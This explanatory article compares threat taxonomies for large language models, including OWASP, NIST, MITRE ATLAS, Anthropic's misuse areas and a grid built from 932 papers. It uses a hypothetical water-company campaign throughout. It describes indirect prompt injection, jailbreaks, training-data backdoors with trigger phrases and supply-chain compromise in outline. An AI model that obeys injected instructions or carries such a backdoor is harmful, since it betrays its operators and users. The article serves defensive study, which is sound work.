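# Threat taxonomies for large language models: technical attacks, social engineering and disinformation

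## What a threat taxonomy sorts, and the three kinds of threat

A threat taxonomy sorts possible attacks or harms into named categories by stated criteria. Security engineers have long used threat taxonomies for ordinary computer systems. The first ones for large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appeared around 2021. The threats commonly fall into three categories. A technical attack makes a model, or the software around it, break its operator's rules. Social engineering deceives a particular person into giving up money, access or information. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive the public.

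### The parts of a deployed language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It produces an answer by drawing one fragment after another from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network connect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many from the open internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Among other things, this gives the model a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal isn't guaranteed, and the model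 contains no line of code forbidding such requests that someone could read and check.

People usually use a language model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content checks. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of security research, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define such a system as a set of software components around a model, and say that a security assessment has to cover weaknesses in all of them.

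For example, a bank might run a customer assistant built on a language model. The bank is the operator, and it writes standing instructions for the model, such as to answer politely and never reveal another customer's balance. When a customer types a question, the software looks up relevant pages in the bank's files and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model may also have tools, which let its output trigger actions such as sending an email or starting a refund. A model that plans and uses tools over many steps with little supervision is called an agent. A filter may check the model's input and output. Finally, a person reads the answer and acts on it.

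An attacker can reach nearly all of this, including the web pages used as training data, the files, the customer's message and the customer. Together these make up the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can affect a system or the people who rely on it. The definition includes people because social engineering and disinformation can succeed without any fault in the software.

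### Threat, vulnerability, harm, risk

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes threat, vulnerability, impact and risk, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit. Impact is the size of the resulting harm, and risk is a function of impact and likelihood, though NIST prescribes no formula. Likelihood combines the estimated chance that someone tries with the estimated chance that the attempt does damage.

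Suppose a fraudster emails the bank's assistant text worded as an order to pay a refund. The threat is this attack. The vulnerability is that the model does not reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from other text it processes. The harm is the lost money. The risk depends on how many fraudsters try the attack, how often it works, and how large a refund the assistant can pay without human approval. Capping refunds at ten pounds would lower the risk without changing the vulnerability.

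So the risk posed by a category of attack depends on how the model is deployed. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false statements, which pose a high risk when a user wants political information but perhaps a low one in creative writing. The paper argues that taxonomies map the field well but are too broad for judging a single deployment. Anyone who ranks the categories has to assume some deployment, even if they don't state it.

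NIST's vocabulary also fits propaganda badly. Its definition of a threat involves unauthorised access to information, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. A person with a paid account who has a chatbot write forty comments on a pension reform, each in a different voice, does none of these things. Every component works as designed, and any weakness lies in the readers and the platforms where they read.

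Taxonomies serve several kinds of work with conflicting needs. In a design review, engineers check each category against their own system. According to NIST, risk assessments inform decisions about security design, funding, and whether a system may operate at all. People who keep incident records need categories stable enough that two of them would file the same case in the same place; otherwise, their counts are meaningless. Laws need definitions too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of regulatory regimes have begun to turn risk management practices into legal requirements. An engineer would sort attacks by the component that needs repair, a fraud investigator by victim, and a legislator by harm.

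### What the attacker has to defeat

The division into technical attacks, social engineering and disinformation makes most sense as a division by obstacle.

A technical attack tries to get past a machine's rules, and the specific input or procedure that does so is an exploit. Three varieties of technical attack recur in the literature. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction, as with the fraudster's email. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in training or retrieved data to change what a model does or says. Success is comparatively easy to recognise, since the operator can usually say what the rule was and whether the machine broke it.

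Social engineering has to get past one person's judgement. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example of a chatty message, written in the voice of a relative, about sharing the cost of a birthday present. The message is the first step in getting the recipient's bank details. The attack succeeds when the recipient hands over those details, without any software malfunctioning.

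Disinformation targets a public's shared understanding of events. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) says that a society's ability to hold truthful, free and productive discussions about public matters is at stake. An operation can succeed without convincing any particular reader, and there is no clear point at which it has succeeded.

Real attacks often combine these kinds of threat. In one of Brundage and colleagues' scenarios, an administrator named Jackie looks after a security robot and likes model trains. An AI system identifies this weakness from her online profile, and she sees an advertisement for a train sale. She opens the brochure, which contains malware that steals the password to the robot. NIST's concept of a threat scenario, a series of separate threat events in order of time, is useful for such cases. The advertisement is social engineering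 because it defeats Jackie's judgement, and the malware is a technical attack because it defeats a computer's rules. The events are easy to classify one by one, but the incident is hard to record on a form that allows only one category.

### Falsehood, intent and concealment

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent, and disinformation as the part of it that someone spreads in order to deceive. Weidinger and colleagues use "misinformation" only for falsehood without intent to mislead. Under their definition, an article made up to deceive people becomes misinformation when someone who believes it shares it. The wider definition is easier to apply, because a reader can often establish that a claim is false without knowing who wrote it or why.

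Propaganda is content meant to move opinion for a cause, and it may be true, false or mixed. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, and its content may also be true. For example, a government could run two hundred accounts under the names of invented residents of a neighbouring country and have them post accurate reports of power cuts there, all day, for a year. A fact-checker would find no errors in the posts, but readers would be wrong about who wrote them, and probably about how bad conditions there were compared with everywhere else.

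A fact-checker can't mark an opinion false, but a campaign can misrepresent how many people hold it. In 2017, automated submissions swamped a US government consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike. Weidinger and colleagues cite this as a case of a false majority opinion. Attacks on the public's understanding of events are usually called "disinformation", but the category also has to include true propaganda from hidden senders.

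### The model as target, tool or channel

A taxonomy needs a second axis for the language model's role, because the obstacle does not determine that role. The model is the target when an attacker tries to change its behaviour. It is a tool when the attacker uses it against other people and it does as requested. It is a channel when somebody else's model carries the attacker's material to a victim.

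Crossing the two axes gives nine cells. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) is the source of several examples below, including the email that spreads itself from one assistant to the next. Phishing, in the middle cell, means posing as a trusted sender to obtain money or information.

| What the attacker has to defeat | Model as target | Model as tool | Model as channel |
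|---|---|---|---|
| A machine's rules (technical attack) | Someone plants examples in training data so that a chosen phrase sets off a chosen output | A criminal has a model write malware for use against ordinary computers | An email carrying instructions makes a mail assistant send the same email on to other assistants |
| One person's judgement (social engineering) | A scammer words a message so that the model screening an employee's mail lets it through | A scammer has a model write a phishing email in the style of the victim's bank | An assistant summarises a doctored web page and gives the user a fraudster's phone number as the bank's |
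| A public's shared picture of events (disinformation) | Planted documents lead an automated fact-checker to pass a false claim | A covert campaign has a model write hundreds of comments by invented citizens | A chatbot repeats a planted story to people who want to know the news |

The grid's cells are unevenly filled. Attacks on the model's own rules, at the top left, have a large research literature. Moia and colleagues searched for work on the security of language models, got 2,217 results, and ended with 198 papers that propose attacks or defences. They excluded the consequences of misuse, and with them most of the tool column. Other schemes have the opposite gap. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a study of financial news, lists three kinds of malicious use that roughly match the rows of the grid: influence at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; and fraud and targeted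 manipulation. All three belong in the tool column because each definition begins with someone using an AI system.

The cell for social engineering with the model as target is nearly empty because social engineering, by definition, means deceiving a person. Sweet-talking a chatbot into breaking its rules is a technical attack, even though people describe it in the language of confidence tricks. The example in the grid qualifies only because there is a person behind the mail filter. The channel column is also thin, because Li and Fung's main cases of models carrying attacks onward are researchers' demonstrations.

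Research on disinformation that targets the model is also sparse. Wei and colleagues sort studies by whether the model acts as attacker, defender or victim. They find that work on misuse grew rapidly after 2023, while work on models as the vulnerable part of a fact-checking system is still comparatively limited but has clearly increased recently. The victims in their scheme are mostly models deployed as defenders. If a fact-checker relies on retrieved documents, for example, an attacker has a reason to plant documents for it to retrieve. The small number of studies is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since it may only mean that few people have looked for them.

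Two of the borders between categories are unclear. Malware that a model writes may target a computer that runs no language model, so that cell extends "technical attack" to cover the rules of any software. Planting documents to mislead a fact-checker would, on its own, count as data poisoning, but it is in the bottom row because the attacker wants the public to believe the fact-checker's verdict.

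### Where the categories came from

Parts of both axes are older than chatbots. Building on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage and colleagues divided malicious uses of AI by what they threaten: digital security (computer systems), physical security (people and infrastructure) and political security (public debate and the policies that result from it). They added that the domains are "not mutually exclusive". Social engineering had no domain of its own. They put tailored phishing under digital security with hacking, which suits an IT department that has to deal with both, but groups a flaw that a programmer can patch with a person's trust in a colleague.

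They also distinguished attackers who use AI as a tool from attackers who target AI systems by exploiting their weaknesses, for example through data poisoning. They had no separate heading for AI as a channel, and in 2018 few people had an assistant that read strangers' text on their behalf.

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, then wrote a taxonomy specifically for language models, with 21 risks in six areas. Misinformation and malicious use are separate areas, so the same false sentence can fall under either, depending on what the user intended. Malicious use covers disinformation, fraud, harmful code, and surveillance and censorship. None of the six areas covers attacks on the model itself.

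The DeepMind group also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021 it marked all four malicious uses as anticipated. The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), moved disinformation to observed but left fraud and malicious code as anticipated. Its evidence for disinformation was a college student's demonstration that GPT-3 could write compelling fake news, and an experiment in which human raters could not tell machine-written fake news from the human kind. Neither was a disinformation campaign, and the 2021 version had already cited both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, while the use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread.

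## How the main taxonomies divide the threats

Weidinger and colleagues tried to cover every way a language model could do harm. Most other schemes are narrower because each serves one profession: programmers, network defenders, risk managers or the investigators at an AI company. A hypothetical campaign helps show what each one leaves out.

A regional water company has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can search the company's shared files. An attacker emails it a brochure containing hidden text. The assistant follows the text as an instruction and sends the attacker the files on a planned reservoir. These include letters from a pipe supplier, so the attacker has an ordinary chatbot write an email in the supplier's style giving a new bank account, and an employee in finance pays £38,000 into it. The attacker then has the chatbot write thirty articles for the website of a fake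 local newspaper. The articles quote the stolen files accurately but add a false claim that the reservoir will poison nearby wells.

### Weaknesses, objectives and techniques

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, lists the ten most critical security risks for applications built on language models. The list is sorted by weaknesses in the application that a developer can repair or contain. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August, and the security vendor Invicti's guide, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), describes the entries. Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning, and Supply Chain (untrustworthy components from outside) concern what gets into the system. Two entries cover leaks. These are Sensitive Information Disclosure and Hidden Context Exposure, which is the leak of the operator's instructions and other material that users aren't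 meant to see. Excessive Agency means the model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, and Unbounded Consumption means outsiders can run up its computing bill. The other entries are Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which affect retrieval, Improper Output Handling, where software passes on the model's output without checking it, and Misinformation.

At the water company, Prompt Injection covers the brochure, Excessive Agency covers the assistant's freedom to send files to strangers, and Sensitive Information Disclosure covers the leak. No entry covers the payment or the newspaper, because no application malfunctioned in either case. In this list, OWASP treats the model only as a component of an application. OWASP first published its separate list for agents in December 2025.

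*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the headings in its index are objectives. In a presentation, Vassilev defines an availability breakdown as disrupting access to the model, an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, and a privacy compromise as revealing information, for instance about the training data. For generative AI, the index also lists misuse violations, which Cisco, the employer of two of the co-authors, describes as an addition to the three older objectives. The last heading, supply chain attacks, is a route into the system rather than an objective.

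Many techniques appear under several headings. The index uses "prompt injection" for attacks typed directly into the model, including jailbreaks, and lists it four times. It lists "indirect prompt injection", where the instruction is in material the model reads, under availability, integrity and privacy. The brochure is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. The fraudulent email is harder to place because prompt injection is the only technique listed under misuse violations. If a chatbot writes the email on request, without being tricked, that doesn't seem to count as an attack.

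ATLAS is a knowledge base that sorts attacks on AI systems by what attackers do. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an intrusion, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration, and a technique is a method of achieving it. The data file for 27 May, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training firm CyberDefenders, 14 of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to having the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

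MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams, so CyberDefenders overstate slightly in describing its case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". One of CyberDefenders' own examples is an exercise that Microsoft's staff ran against Microsoft. In September 2025 MITRE began grading each technique by the evidence for its use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the matrix by these grades, which is advisable when counting real attacks.

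ATLAS includes phishing as a way to get a foothold near an AI system. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 MITRE made Social Engineering a technique of its own in ATT&CK, with impersonation and email spoofing beneath it. ATT&CK changed again in the October release, which added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A defender therefore needs three MITRE catalogues to cover the water company's whole case, and even then the newspaper has no obvious place. No ATLAS tactic concerns public opinion. The closest is Impact, which CyberDefenders' summary describes very broadly, as including the use of an AI system "for harm".

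### A grid built from 932 papers

These schemes rest largely on expert judgement about which headings to have. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the research literature instead. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had a language model extract the attacks named in 932 papers. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted these under 507 headings. Of the headings, 77 are methods for generating attacks, and 106 have no supporting paper and were added from the wider security literature and from reasoning about possible threats. The taxonomy covers only attacks through the input of a model already in use, so it excludes poisoned training data.

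Each heading also has a place on a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, an older checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The technique depends on which defence the attack bypasses: the priority of the operator's instructions, the model's training to refuse, the input filter, safety training that covers only text, the border between instructions and outside data, or the protection of the model's internal workings. The numbers below are counts of headings.

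| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

The attacks in the Persuasion column always persuade the model, even though they resemble social engineering. One of them, for example, deceives a model into misusing tools it is allowed to use. The grid doesn't include people as victims. It also leaves out spoofing, or pretending to be someone else, which is how the email to the accounts department works. The researchers dropped spoofing from STRIDE because it doesn't apply to attacks on a model's input.

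In the top two rows, an attack that succeeds once the model has produced harmful output is a safety bypass, and one that needs the model to take an action is hijacking. Tricking a chatbot into composing a threatening letter is therefore a safety bypass, while tricking an assistant into posting the letter is hijacking. The rule is simple and reflects a real difference in what a defender can do, because the operator can remove an assistant's ability to send letters. It is harder to apply when the surrounding software acts on text by itself. Invicti mentions chat programs that automatically load outside material referred to in a model's answer, and loading it can send data out. The model has only written text in this case, but the damage comes from an action.

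The rule also doesn't settle where hijacking ends and exfiltration begins. The water company's case could be either, because the attacker wanted information and got it by making the assistant act. The grid has no heading that combines exfiltration with indirect injection, but when Iyer and colleagues place existing benchmarks on it, they put two of them, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, in that cell. Most likely, they filed attacks like the brochure under hijacking because of the action, and filed the benchmarks under both headings because of the goal.

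They used the grid mainly to find gaps in these benchmarks, standard sets of attacks for testing models. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover indirect injection for hijacking and for exfiltration. Together the three cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), and three further benchmarks add none. None of the six benchmarks tests the Service Disruption row or the Model Internals column, although one published attack in an untested cell makes a model generate 46 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that operators pay for.

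The benchmarks cover about 80% of the headings, though, because they test the attacks that researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count by cells because they consider research attention a poor measure of danger. That is fair, but counting by cells assumes that a cell with one heading deserves as much testing as a cell with 125. Leaving out the empty cells makes little difference, as the benchmarks then cover 5 of the remaining 19 cells, or 26%.

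### What OWASP means by "Misinformation"

The Misinformation entry in OWASP's list is about unreliable model output rather than propaganda. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition defines misinformation as model output that is wrong, unfounded or misleading, yet plausible enough to sway a person, an automated process or an agent. The causes include ambiguous prompts, biased data and hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but invented content.

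The previous edition has clearer examples. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit over wrong information its chatbot gave travellers, and the legal cases ChatGPT invented, which caused trouble in court. In one of its scenarios, a company's medical chatbot gives patients poor information, and OWASP points out that this needs no attacker. The new edition extends the idea to agents. In Invicti's illustration, a programming assistant reports a critical security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

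Attackers can still be involved. OWASP's 2025 entry describes criminals who publish malicious software under names that coding assistants tend to invent, so that a programmer who trusts the assistant installs it. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training vendor's page on the same risk, adds that an attacker may word an ordinary-looking claim so that the model repeats something false. SecureFlag treats prompt injection and data poisoning as separate risks, even when they lead to misinformation, and uses "misinformation" only for the resulting failure, a false statement on which someone acts. If a propagandist plants a story and the water company's assistant repeats it to staff, this scheme classes the planting as poisoning and only the repetition as misinformation.

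The thirty newspaper articles, on the other hand, don't belong in the entry. The chatbot wrote what its user asked for, and the people the articles mislead don't use any application that OWASP's readers maintain. The recommended remedies confirm this, because they help an operator who wants true answers. Infosecurity Magazine mentions grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. An attacker who wants a particular false answer would leave such features switched off. Misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh place in 2026 is therefore not evidence about whether propaganda had got worse.

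NIST's adversarial taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes inaccuracy that occurs outside adversarial use. The other scheme therefore covers the medical chatbot, but NIST's does not.

### Schemes that start from harm and misuse

The schemes that do have room for the newspaper begin with consequences. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI, defines twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse, from chemical and biological weapons to copyright and environmental damage. It labels each by "the outcome, object, or source of the risk", which means that the criterion changes from one entry to the next. Three of the entries matter here:

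- Confabulation is confident but false output, roughly what OWASP means by misinformation.
- Information Security covers easier hacking, malware and phishing, and also a larger attack surface for attacks on AI systems themselves.
- Information Integrity covers content that may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction, or that someone could use in a large-scale disinformation campaign.

Disinformation thus has its own category, separate from security, while social engineering is placed under security as phishing. Information Security also covers both attacks that use a model and attacks on one. The water company's brochure and the email to accounts would both go there, although one deceived a machine and the other a person. Information Integrity overlaps with Confabulation, since a chatbot that states an opinion as fact could be filed under either. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping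 the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and societal risks. Information Integrity and Information Security both fall under misuse, and Data Privacy appears in all three groups.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024), a study of reported incidents, divides misuse more simply, into exploiting a model's abilities and compromising the system. This separates the brochure from everything that follows it. The email and the newspaper fall in the same top-level category because in both, the chatbot did its normal job for a dishonest user.

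AI companies' categories reflect the misuse they see in the accounts they shut down. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Claude's maker, Anthropic, covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, scams and fraud, influence operations, surveillance, the development of conventional weapons, biological misuse, and distillation. Claude is mainly a tool in the first six areas but the target in distillation, where someone trains another model on its output to copy its abilities. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they aren't typical misuse, so the number of cases in an area doesn't show how common that kind of misuse is.

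The category names leave some doubt about where a case belongs. Phishing emails in a Russian espionage case are listed under cyber operations, even though scams and fraud are a separate category. A case seems to count as a cyber operation if the attacker breaks into a computer system, and any deception along the way is treated as part of the break-in. Motive can't separate the two categories, because the cyber cases also include gangs that extort money.

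DISARM is a framework for describing influence operations that borrows ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques. It clearly covers a fake newspaper, but it covers a hijacked assistant, if at all, only as the source of the newspaper's material.

### The same campaign in every scheme

In the table, a step is "named" if the scheme gives it its own category, "merged" if it shares a category with a different kind of threat, and "omitted" if it has no clear place in the scheme.

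| Scheme | Hidden text makes the assistant send out files | Tailored email defrauds an employee | Stolen files feed a fake news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM Top 10 | Named: Prompt Injection, with two further entries for the leak and the excess permissions | Omitted | Omitted, despite the entry called Misinformation |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Named: indirect prompt injection, under privacy compromises | Omitted, unless the attacker had to jailbreak the chatbot | Omitted, with the same exception |
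| MITRE, ATLAS | Named: prompt injection, followed by exfiltration | Omitted as fraud; phishing counts as a way into an AI system | Merged at best, into Impact |
| Iyer and colleagues | Named: indirect injection, under hijacking | Omitted | Omitted |
| NIST, generative AI profile | Merged into Information Security | Merged into Information Security | Named: Information Integrity |
| Marchal and colleagues | Named: compromising the system | Merged into exploiting a model's abilities | Merged into exploiting a model's abilities |
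| DISARM | Omitted as an attack on a model | Omitted | Named |
| Anthropic, harm areas | Merged into cyber operations, if the attacker used Claude | Named: scams and fraud | Named: influence operations |

Anthropic's list is the only one that puts the three steps in three different categories, and it does so only if the attacker used Claude each time. The schemes that cover the brochure in the most detail cover the newspaper the least. The tailored email is the worst covered overall, since most of the schemes either omit it or include it in a broader category. Email fraud is much older than language models, and people who study attacks on models can reasonably regard it as outside their field.

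Because of this split, the water company might record a prompt injection, its bank a payment fraud, and a researcher who comes across the website an influence operation, with nothing in the records to connect them. ATLAS handles sequence best, since each of its case studies lists the techniques in the order the attacker used them, but its sequence would stop before the newspaper. Mapping one taxonomy to another helps a little. Invicti notes that the 2026 OWASP list has an appendix mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's generative AI profile. But OWASP has no category for the newspaper, so the appendix can't link it to the other frameworks.

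### What makes a scheme good

Counting attacks requires categories that don't overlap, or the same attack will be counted twice. The grid in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* aims for this by giving each heading one target and one technique. NIST's index of adversarial attacks instead lists prompt injection four times. For an engineer reviewing a design, the repetition is a useful reminder that an attacker can use one opening for several purposes, but adding up incidents under those headings would produce meaningless totals.

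Coverage is harder to judge because nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare with. Iyer and colleagues partially checked their taxonomy against the references of an independent survey, which included 26 attack papers within their scope. Only 8 of these were in their collection, but the taxonomy already had categories for the techniques in the other 18. Broad categories make this easier. Sixty of theirs each cover ten or more distinct techniques, and one, for altered images, covers 126. Any scheme can reach full coverage by including an "other" category, but its coverage is then uninformative.

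Categories also have to stay the same long enough to show a trend. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 the following May, and Cunningham and Dotter report that it now has monthly releases. Most of that growth probably came from contributors writing up attacks on agents, so it shouldn't be read as a 50% rise in what attackers do. In 2026, OWASP replaced System Prompt Leakage with the wider Hidden Context Exposure, so a tally under the old name can't simply continue under the new one.

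To measure agreement, Iyer and colleagues had two annotators sort the same 115 attacks. The annotators chose the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time. For the choice among individual headings, the researchers report a kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

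Correcting for chance agreement matters when a scheme puts most items in one category. The top row of the grid holds 74% of all headings, so two coders sorting at random in the grid's proportions would pick the same row about 58% of the time. A second language model re-sorted 200 attacks and matched the first model's row in 94.5% of cases. Corrected for a 58% chance rate, that is a kappa of roughly 0.87, which is still high. The two models agreed on the exact cell only 80.5% of the time, mostly because they differed over the technique, which suggests that an attack's target is easier to classify than its technique.

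These coders all sorted attacks from research papers, which describe carefully how each attack was done. But the accounts clerk at the water company would know only that £38,000 had gone to the wrong bank account, and might never learn that a brochure was involved.

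## Technical attacks on models and their software

Security engineers classify the damage from a technical attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. These categories match the three older objectives in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, who call confidentiality "privacy".

The brochure attack on the water company compromised integrity when the assistant followed the hidden text, and then confidentiality when it sent out the files. Attacks on language models often happen in this order, because an attacker who gets a model to obey the wrong instructions can make it disclose any data it can access.

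The table lists attacks in order, from those on a system's training data to those that run up its computing bill. It omits excessive agency because this is a weakness that makes other attacks worse, rather than an attack.

| Attack | What goes in | What comes out | Property lost | Standard defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Planted documents | Behaviour the attacker chose, often only after a trigger phrase | Integrity, or availability if the output is useless | Filtering the data, testing the finished model |
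| Compromised component | An altered model file, library or program | Whatever the attacker built in | Any of the three | Trusted suppliers, checks that files are unaltered |
| Extraction and distillation | Huge numbers of queries | Answers for building a copy of the model | Confidentiality | Finding and banning linked accounts |
| Training-data leakage | Queries that set off recall | Passages from the training data | Confidentiality | Cleaning the data, filtering the output |
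| Jailbreak | A user's message | Content the developer trained the model to refuse | Integrity | Refusal training, classifiers |
| Prompt injection | Instructions inside text that should be data | An answer or action the attacker chose | Integrity, then often confidentiality | Training, filters, limits on the model's tools |
| Resource exhaustion | Requests that are expensive to answer | Slow service or a large bill | Availability | Caps on length, rate and spending |

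### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is possible because developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers most often study backdoors, a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger, so it is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

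Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish, and checked whether the model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger.

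They measured perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) to the power −1/*N*. A perplexity of 20 is like guessing each token from 20 equally likely ones. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly damaged. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 for every size of model, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

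The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as some earlier work assumed, they would have to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Because the model's size didn't change, dilution itself seems to matter little.

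This does not yet show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one, such as sabotaging code on particular occasions, might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

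Developers can filter their data before training and search the finished model for backdoors afterwards. They have the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has chosen the documents, but they must find a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions. Propagandists who seed the web with a political story for chatbots to repeat also exploit training data, but they don't need a trigger.

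### Compromised components

An attacker who can alter a finished component does not need to influence its training. Many operators download model weights, software libraries and tools published by others, and an altered component runs with whatever access the operator gives it. Invicti notes that the 2026 edition of OWASP's Supply Chain entry includes misplaced trust in such files.

The criminal cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involve the software around the model. One operation ran websites offering cheap access to several companies' models. Visitors installed what looked like a popular programming tool, which collected the passwords and access keys on their computers. Another group, GTG-50021, sold discounted access to Claude that actually ran on a different model, while its software stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. These customers lost confidentiality because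 their credentials were stolen, and integrity because the answers came from a model they hadn't chosen.

The usual protections are buying through authorised channels and checking a file's digital signature, which shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but neither helps if the publisher is the attacker.

### Copying the model and its training data

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer's filters and account checks. An attacker can also learn a lot about a model through its public interface, without breaking into the developer's servers. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct the model or part of it. In distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a "student" model that imitates the "teacher".

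Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, and attributes such campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, it reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns mainly sought the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer. According to Anthropic, a model trained on this reasoning can improve even at tasks that the copied exchanges barely cover, but the original model's safeguards don't carry over.

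Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also compromised the confidentiality of some of their own customers by silently forwarding their requests to Claude, showing them Claude's answers, and saving exchanges for training. The forwarded material included working credentials for a Russian government database. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check the account data behind its attributions.

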